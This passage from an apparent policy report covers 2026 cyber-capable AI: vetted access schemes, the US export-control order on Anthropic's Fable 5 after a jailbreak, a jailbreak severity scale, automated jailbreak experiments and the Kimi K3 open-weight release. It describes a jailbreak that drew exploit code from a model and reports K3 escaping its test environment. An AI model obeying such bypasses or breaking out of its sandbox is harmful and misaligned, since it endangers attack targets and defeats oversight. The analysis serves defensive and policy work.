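| Verified professionals | 100,000 | 20 | 19 | 6,000 | 0.3% |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 980 | 931 | 3,990 | 19% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

Blocking the professionals whenever the alarm sounds would interrupt 6,000 legitimate sessions to stop 19 of the 20 malicious ones. Relaxing the block for them would avoid those interruptions and leave reviewers with a much more useful set of alarms from everyone else. However, the users behind the 20 malicious sessions now have a model that will do more for them. One session in which GPT-6 Cyber attacks a hospital could do more damage than hundreds in which a guarded model refuses to help, so the number of malicious users matters less as the model they use becomes more dangerous.

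An identity check also cannot show that the verified person is the one using the account. OpenAI addresses this by requiring individual Blue members to have a physical security key, which makes a stolen password useless on its own. The key does not help if an intruder controls a computer where the member is signed in.

It also does not stop an insider who is authorized to sign in, like the contractor's employee whose credentials reportedly let outsiders use Mythos Preview. A vetted user may also have intended misuse from the start. A foreign intelligence service could set up a real security company with real staff and do honest work for months before using its access for espionage. GTG-1002 only had to claim to work for a legitimate firm. Verification would make that lie harder to pull off and give investigators a name to start from, but it would not reveal the user's purpose.

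Verifying users complements monitoring but cannot replace it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that, for its strongest cyber model, OpenAI added identity requirements, more frequent automatic check-ins during high-risk work and more monitoring for rule-breaking.

### Many verified users or a small circle

OpenAI argues for wide access partly on grounds of fairness. In April it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted clear, objective criteria, applied automatically where possible. Its other argument is about time. The October policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", much like the head start that Glasswing was meant to provide. If the window is short, a competent defender who waits months for approval could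 lose much of it.

Wide access also brings in people who know systems that no outsider would examine. A model company can scan Firefox or Linux itself, but it cannot scan the billing software of a town's water supplier without the town's cooperation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports a programme that gives priority to such defenders, including local governments, community banks and operators of water and electricity systems. The programme offers access, training and technical assistance.

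The argument for limiting access to a small group is that each added member is another way for the model to reach a malicious user. Suppose each member organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting this happen, independently of the others. The chance that it happens at least once in a year is about 39% with 50 members and almost 100% with 1,000. Since OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, it should assume that someone is misusing an account at any given time.

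A small group can also achieve a lot by working on widely used software. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. It also helped them develop exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million. Because OpenAI's own researchers did this work, it is evidence that the model is useful but little evidence of the value of giving it to thousands of others.

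Reports differ on how many of the flaws OpenAI found had been patched by the launch on 5 November. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the software's owners had patched them all. Mehraj says only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to the Linux maintainers with proposed patches. Mehraj's more cautious account is easier to believe, given how slowly volunteers had been able to patch the flaws found through Glasswing.

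The evidence is better for giving many people a tool with a narrower purpose. OpenAI says its scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by mid-April. The product checks a customer's code, confirms the problems it finds and proposes patches. OpenAI can offer it widely without giving every customer a model that will attack a live address.

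The two companies' schemes have become more similar in practice. Anthropic began with partners it had picked and by October was taking applications for several tiers. OpenAI opened its scheme to individuals but keeps Red for organisations and GPT-6 Cyber for those it approves separately. OpenAI's criteria are less objective than it promised in April. Its help page lists identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The page describes no appeal against a refusal.

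According to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch, some security researchers complain that even Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strongest for work that an open model can already do well, because refusing to help a verified defender with it protects nobody, and weaker for abilities that only Astra or GPT-6 Cyber has. OpenAI's framework allows for some of this reasoning. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer.

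The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed moving some of these choices to the federal government through a programme of differential access, which means shaping who can use a capability, and when, so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Its earlier report for AI developers, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), recommends promoting wide access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones and denying access to the most dangerous by default, while giving defenders priority in every case.

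A federal programme could set public criteria, hear appeals and give priority to a small water company that no AI developer has reason to seek out. It could also draw on what agencies know about critical systems and foreign front companies. But some government agencies use unpatched software flaws to spy on adversaries and may not want every defender to find them. Foreign hospitals and software maintainers would still depend on American decisions, made by the government instead of a company, and the programme could control access only to closed models.

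## The US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government had already become involved in these choices in June 2026. It first introduced a voluntary scheme for developers, and ten days later it issued a binding order to Anthropic.

### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

President Trump set up the scheme in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, decides this with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before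 releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. This limit applies only to the scheme. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

Tom's Hardware reported that in May Trump had walked away from an earlier draft with a 90-day window. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the 30-day window as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could fit a 30-day review into their other preparations without delaying a release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order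 sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the scheme was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities".

Other parts of the order deal with the repair problem that Glasswing exposed. Trump told the Treasury to work with industry to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and set priorities for patching. He also told the government's civilian cyber agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

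The agencies finished the framework almost on time, but they have disclosed little of it. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Four days later, Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) described many details of the process as confidential. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October, objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and that the government has no public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the evaluations and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria.

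There is good reason to keep the test itself secret, since publishing it would help developers train for it and show adversaries what the NSA looks for. The reason for not telling a water company how to qualify as a partner is less clear.

### The letter of 12 June and the shutdown

Anthropic received the order in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after it had released Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model. This included giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed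 available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticized the government's letter for giving no specific details of the security concern. The company understood from officials that the concern was a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if the government treated every developer this way, new releases would essentially stop.

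After two weeks of negotiation, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for a limited first release after OpenAI showed them what the models could do. The announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the developer, called this a "short-term step" while the company and the administration worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI expected wider availability within weeks. Officially this was a request, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor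 lose its newest product.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions as detecting security risks, collaborating on standards and reporting malicious activity.

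Anthropic published a more specific list of commitments. It promised to give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. If Anthropic broke one of these promises, the department's obvious remedy would be to send another letter.

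Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had denied that any such approval was required.

Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. On 30 June only the approved American organisations had it, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

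### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It can send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for exports that the published rules would allow without one. The letter binds the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to consult the public first. In 2022 BIS used such a letter to require Nvidia to get a licence before selling its best AI chips to China or Russia.

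Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. For example, BIS could require a licence for a shipment of radio equipment to a trading firm that it suspects of supplying Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which these grounds supported a licence requirement for every foreign person.

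According to the firm, the order would also mark the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule extended controls to weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something else, such as a blueprint for building a pump. The letter did not identify anything that people needed Fable 5 to develop, produce or use.

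The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. The law counts some transfers as exports even if nothing crosses a border. For example, an American company that shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its California office has made a "deemed export" to Canada. That rule could plausibly cover a foreign Anthropic employee who works with the code or weights. It fits a customer poorly, because the customer sends a question and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers.

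In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS had held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code reaches the user. Companies across the industry have relied on those opinions. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, although a pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means.

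The department could reply that some of Fable 5's answers, such as a working exploit, are themselves sensitive technology. That is a reason to control those answers, but it does not obviously justify requiring a licence when a Canadian lawyer has the model summarise a contract.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to set the order aside. The company argued that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. This argument was especially important because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. The department lifted the controls while the case was pending, before any court had ruled on the order. That left the court little to undo, which normally weakens such a suit, though judges sometimes continue if the government could easily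 do the same thing again.

### The precedent of intrusion software

Governments had tried before to control hacking tools through export law. The roughly 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of arms and dual-use items, which each state then controls under its own law. In December 2013 they added to these lists equipment and software specially designed to create, operate or deliver "intrusion software", and technology for developing intrusion software. They mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

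The entry on technology caused trouble because it could cover ordinary security research. A researcher in Berlin who found a flaw in an American product might need a licence to send the manufacturer a full explanation of how to exploit it. When BIS proposed a strict American version in 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States did not put its version into effect until 2022, with a licence exception for most legitimate security work.

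Lutnick's letter of 12 June had no exemptions for defenders like those that took four years to write into the international list. The older control would probably not have covered Fable 5, because Anthropic had not specially designed the model for intrusion. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could fill the gap in a more orderly way by identifying the technical features of the models that worry it and publishing a control in a temporary category that its rules already provide for new items. Other developers would then know whether their models were covered.

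### How serious the jailbreak was

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that sells access to Anthropic's models, found the jailbreak. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company told senior officials that such a bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working exploits.

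Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It reported that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. It also tested whether eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all eight did.

This is good evidence that attackers did not need Fable 5 to get these results, but weaker evidence about the technique's limits, because a technique that exposed simple flaws in one program might expose difficult ones in another. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock any abilities unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Its first statement also described only the identification of known, minor flaws and left out the exploit code.

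The exploit code is the hardest part for Anthropic to dismiss. On 2 July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. In principle, the list allows the model to find flaws that other widely available models can find. But exploit development is among the high-risk activities Anthropic means to block, and the list has no exception for easy exploits.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones. By Anthropic's account, the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. Government testers had also worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The order responded to a single new finding that officials and the company had no agreed way to assess,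 not to a lack of earlier testing.

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean a tenth as many failures as 99%. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which makes defenders' work harder.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale on the same day as its list, having worked on it with Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

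| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

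The assessor adds up the scores to get a level from 0 (no practical concern) to 4 (critical). Each level should represent several times more danger than the one below. The assessor cannot lower the resulting level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has produced a critical new flaw in widely used software.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets a 0 overall, and the assessment ends there. Riegler and colleagues write that a zero requires a publicly available tool to produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without additional expert help.

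Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate 0.

By this standard the Amazon finding would also rate 0, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The rating depends on which models are used for comparison, and a developer assessing a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to choose ones that lower the score. The scale also measures only what a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other models. The same bypass therefore scores lower as public models improve, even though an attack using it would harm a hospital just as much. That is appropriate when deciding whether to withdraw a single model, because attackers could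 switch to another, but it would be a mistake to use the scores to judge how dangerous the available models are as a whole.

### What jailbreak and hacking tests measure

The Amazon researchers had tested a model with a particular prompt on a particular task, and the government responded by restricting the model. Riegler and colleagues use two experiments to argue that offensive ability depends on the model, the harness and the test together.

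In the first experiment, five copies of a very small model tried to jailbreak GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each copy used a different strategy, and over 15 rounds the group kept and recombined the attempts that worked best. The three tasks were to get instructions for explosives, a template for a deceptive email and help with breaking into a computer. This produced 225 attacks on each target. A model from the rival developer judged the answers, and a researcher then read every answer it had counted as a success. Later, three automated graders scored the answers using published criteria.

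| Share of attacks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful according to the rival's model | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harmful content according to the human reader | 45.8% | 0% |
| Harmful according to the three graders | 42.7%, 44.0%, 13.6% | 11.6%, 4.9%, 1.9% |

The judge had often mistaken neatly structured refusals from Claude Sonnet 4 for compliance. A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed a large difference in how much harm they allowed.

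The evidence that the models differ is stronger than the evidence that Claude's answers contained zero harm. One person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, and all three graders found at least some harm in Claude's answers. The reader also skipped answers that the judge had scored low, which may have contained additional harmful content. Both models were out of date by mid-2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about Fable 5.

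In the second experiment, the researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. The same small model found all nine when it ran in a harness that included a search for suspicious code patterns, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. The researchers then removed the pattern search, the hand-made inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. Without these, the model identified the right line for two of the nine flaws. None of the inputs it wrote made the program crash, so it confirmed none of the flaws.

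The researchers had refined the harness against these same nine flaws through five versions, so its perfect score is very weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. Conventional tools did nearly all the work, and another part of the harness had already found the one flaw credited to the model. The researchers also did not try a larger model, which might have needed much less help. The experiment does show that a single score can badly mislead readers who attribute it to the model alone.

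Stronger systems provide better evidence. Riegler's team cites AgentFlow, a program that automatically searches for better harnesses. Its developers compared published harnesses running the same model on 89 tasks and found success rates from 20% to 80%. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser, though this took a week on a cluster of 192 processors.

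An order against one model therefore leaves attackers with much of what they need. The GTG-1002 operators had built their own harness, and a group like that could connect it to another model if it lost access to Claude. How much the switch would hinder them depends on the task. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that the choice of model can determine whether the hardest operations succeed, but it apparently made no difference for the flaws in the Amazon report.

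Riegler and colleagues accept that restricting models is necessary, because someone with a better harness may get more out of a model than its developer did in testing. They also want whoever builds the harness to have a duty to assess offensive ability, which European law does not clearly impose. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and building a harness takes no training. The proposed duty would apply to evaluators, companies and buyers that rely on such tests, since criminals would ignore it.

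### Whether the order was justified

The case for the order rests mainly on timing. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. When officials learned of the bypass, they could not know how broad it was. If it had proved broad, every further day online would have given attackers a chance to use it. Taking a closed model offline can be undone within hours, unlike a successful attack on a hospital. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use them.

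That is a reasonable argument for suspending Fable 5 for a few days while experts checked the finding. It does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which only those partners could use. They lost access for at least two weeks, roughly 4 to 8% of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic had expected many rivals to take to catch up.

The order was also poorly targeted. It cut off nurses in Toronto and engineers in Tokyo because of a risk from Chinese and Russian intelligence services, which could still use GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model to get the results in the Amazon report. The order may also have discouraged companies from reporting jailbreaks, since Amazon's useful research eventually led to its own customers losing the model.

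The episode gave the government a better classifier and a promise of early access to Anthropic's safeguards. But Anthropic had already been working with officials on testing safeguards for almost two years, and the officials probably did not need a worldwide shutdown to get these improvements.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft paper from the University of Surrey in Britain, that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the United States can withdraw within days, even from allies. They regard this mostly as a future danger, because most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings, which a country can fix without a frontier model. The danger will grow if defenders come to rely on such models.

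Few countries could train a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models as a hedge.

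The hedge would protect against a repeat of what happened in June, because the US government cannot switch off a model that a British hospital runs on its own machines. It would also create a new dependence on China, whose companies now lead in releasing such models and whose government has drafted its own export controls on AI.

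## Kimi K3 and the decision to publish weights

Two weeks after Fable 5 came back, the Beijing company Moonshot AI made that hedge much stronger. On 16 July 2026 it opened its new model Kimi K3 to users of its own service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, which it did. For the eleven days before publication, K3 was in practice a closed model, and Moonshot could still have changed its mind.

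### What Moonshot tested and published

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI gave results for coding, office work and image understanding, and conceded that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. None of the results measured how much K3 would help someone attack a computer system. The closest thing to a safety warning was a note on "excessive proactiveness". K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, so Moonshot advised developers to write explicit limits into their instructions.

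The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot also released a technical report and some of its software, including tools for running AI agents at scale. The licence mainly protects Moonshot's revenue, and criminals will ignore it. It requires a business that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $20 million in a year, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

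Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Few organisations can do this, so most people will rent access to the model. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. These providers can monitor and ban their customers, so a small criminal group that has to rent K3 still risks detection, although it can move to another provider. A state can buy the hardware and avoid providers.

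Nobody could now do to K3 what Anthropic did to Fable 5 in June. A government could order hosting companies on its territory to stop offering the model and press Hugging Face, the website where Moonshot posted the files, to remove them. But existing copies would keep working, with whatever safeguards their holders left in place. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that China's rules for public AI services require security assessments and filings but give its government no power to recall copies held abroad.

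### What outside testers found

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 while it was available only as a service. They published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. K3 never reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

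K3 did better on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That success shows that an open-weight model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network unaided once it has a foothold, though the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

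K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. An attacker who downloads K3 gets everything the testers measured, but an ordinary account with an American company only gives access to a model with its safeguards on.

The assessment was preliminary and rested on few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and reached similar conclusions. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved one. K3 solved nothing in the firm's hardest set, which requires original research on real software.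 K3 also escaped its isolated environment during one outside cyber test, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*.

### How far open models trail

AISI based its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, before it could test K3 in the same way. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those needing only a technical background to those needing ten or more years of security experience. AISI then looked for closed models with similar success rates and compared the release dates.

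GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The upper figure of seven months comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models even when it was new. For long attacks, the range therefore describes GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek V4-Pro.

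AISI's internal tests had put the lag at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk. AISI considers the evidence from its ranges weaker than that from the short tasks, because it has few ranges and because a model may stall on one through either poor planning or a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

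The estimate compares open models with closed models that predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that the estimate does not predict how soon an open model will match those two. K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. That result fits the estimate, but K3 completed no exploits, which suggests a longer lag in that skill.

### The choices before release

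Moonshot had alternatives to publishing K3 as it was. It could have tested what an attacker could make the model do by retraining it. Ordinary tests cannot show this because they measure the model as the developer trained it.

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, the larger of which runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how the researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, they let it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which breaking into a practice system reveals a hidden piece of text, and rewarded it for succeeding.

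The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it offered at most a small gain in biology and no substantial advance overall. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The method is still a good one, but its reassuring result came from testing weaker models. By June 2026, an open-weight model had caught up with the best closed models of February on AISI's short tasks. Developers also now know more about how much the harness matters, and a developer that tests a retrained model in only one harness may badly underestimate what others will do with it. If every developer compares its new model with existing open ones, each release can pass the test by being only slightly more capable than the last, while the capability available to attackers keeps growing.

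Removing cyber material from the training data is another option. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot did this for a later model, K3.1 Pro, which scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. No independent party has verified those figures. Such a modest drop is plausible, because Anthropic's researchers attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove. An attacker can also put some of the material back with further training.

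Developers can try to build safeguards that survive such retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that these safeguards will withstand only a limited amount of tampering and that companies currently have little incentive to develop them.

Before releasing a model, a developer can also use it to search important software for flaws and warn the affected vendors, much as Anthropic did through Glasswing. This addresses only the flaws the developer finds. Users with other harnesses and targets will find more, and vendors need time to write and distribute patches.

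Publishing a weaker version first, or waiting, gives defenders some of that time. OpenAI did both with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing smaller versions first and the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement. A weaker version is less useful to both attackers and defenders. Withholding the weights altogether keeps the developer in control of the model but sacrifices the advantages that lead many people to choose open weights.

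### A model of who gains from release

The best choice depends on whom each option delays. Commey's mathematical model of the problem divides people into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are numerous and scattered, include volunteer maintainers and small organisations, and often have none of the sophisticated adversaries' other ways to get access.

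If a developer withholds its model, adversaries and defenders each obtain an adequate substitute after a random wait, at rates λ_S and λ_D respectively. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Whenever λ_S is larger than λ_D, withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders, once later years are discounted.

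That alone does not make release the better policy. Commey ranks policies by total welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the benefit from access at time t, and H is the harm, which includes opportunistic misuse and rises as adversaries gain capability relative to defenders. The discount rate ρ gives later years less weight. I is a one-off loss, which for open weights reflects that nobody can recall them.

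The model assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant and does not depend on the other group. It also assumes that access is all or nothing and that sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguards. In the main version, everyone can use published weights immediately, which is clearly wrong for K3 given the hardware it needs. When Commey allows for delays, publishing at once with safeguards is better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders start using the weights before adversaries do.

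The condition for release is simplest when a hostile state already has an equally good model, so that withholding takes nothing away from it. Publishing with safeguards is then better than controlled access if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

The terms on the left are yearly changes caused by release: the extra benefit of access (Δb), the harm that defenders prevent with the model (Δh) and the extra opportunistic misuse (Δm). The term on the right is the added one-off loss, converted into a yearly amount.

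Commey's starting values, in arbitrary units, imply an extra benefit of 0.260 and extra misuse of 0.211. The one-off loss is 0.38, equivalent to 0.133 a year at a discount rate of 0.35. Release is therefore better only if defenders use the model to prevent more than 0.084 units of harm a year. If opportunistic misuse were twice as common, they would have to prevent more than 0.295. Withholding can therefore be right because of the many lesser attackers, even when it does nothing to stop a hostile state.

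If the adversary does not yet have a substitute, how quickly it could get one also matters. In a simplified version of the model, release can become the better policy once this speed, λ_S, passes a threshold. There may be no threshold, because at any speed, severe misuse can make control better and large benefits can make release better.

Commey also gives a formula for whether a head start works. If selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate μ, the chance that they do so before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes at time τ is

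μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

With the starting values of 2.5 for μ, an average of just under five months, and 0.95 for λ_S, the formula gives these results:

| Head start before publication | Chance that a defender is protected in time |
|---|---|
| 11 days, the gap for K3 | 7% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No publication at all | 72% |

On these numbers, waiting six months provides most of the benefit of waiting, while waiting eleven days provides very little. K3's eleven-day wait did not really give defenders a head start anyway, since anyone could use Moonshot's service from the first day.

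Commey stresses that all the inputs are illustrative, and the conclusions change with them. Across 2,048 combinations of values, publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, a defender-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7% with a narrower range of values, and in 32.3% with a wider one. These shares don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. Nobody has measured how long real adversaries need to find a substitute, or how many additional attackers a public release enables, and supporters of openness and of withholding disagree mainly about these two quantities.

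### Openness and withholding

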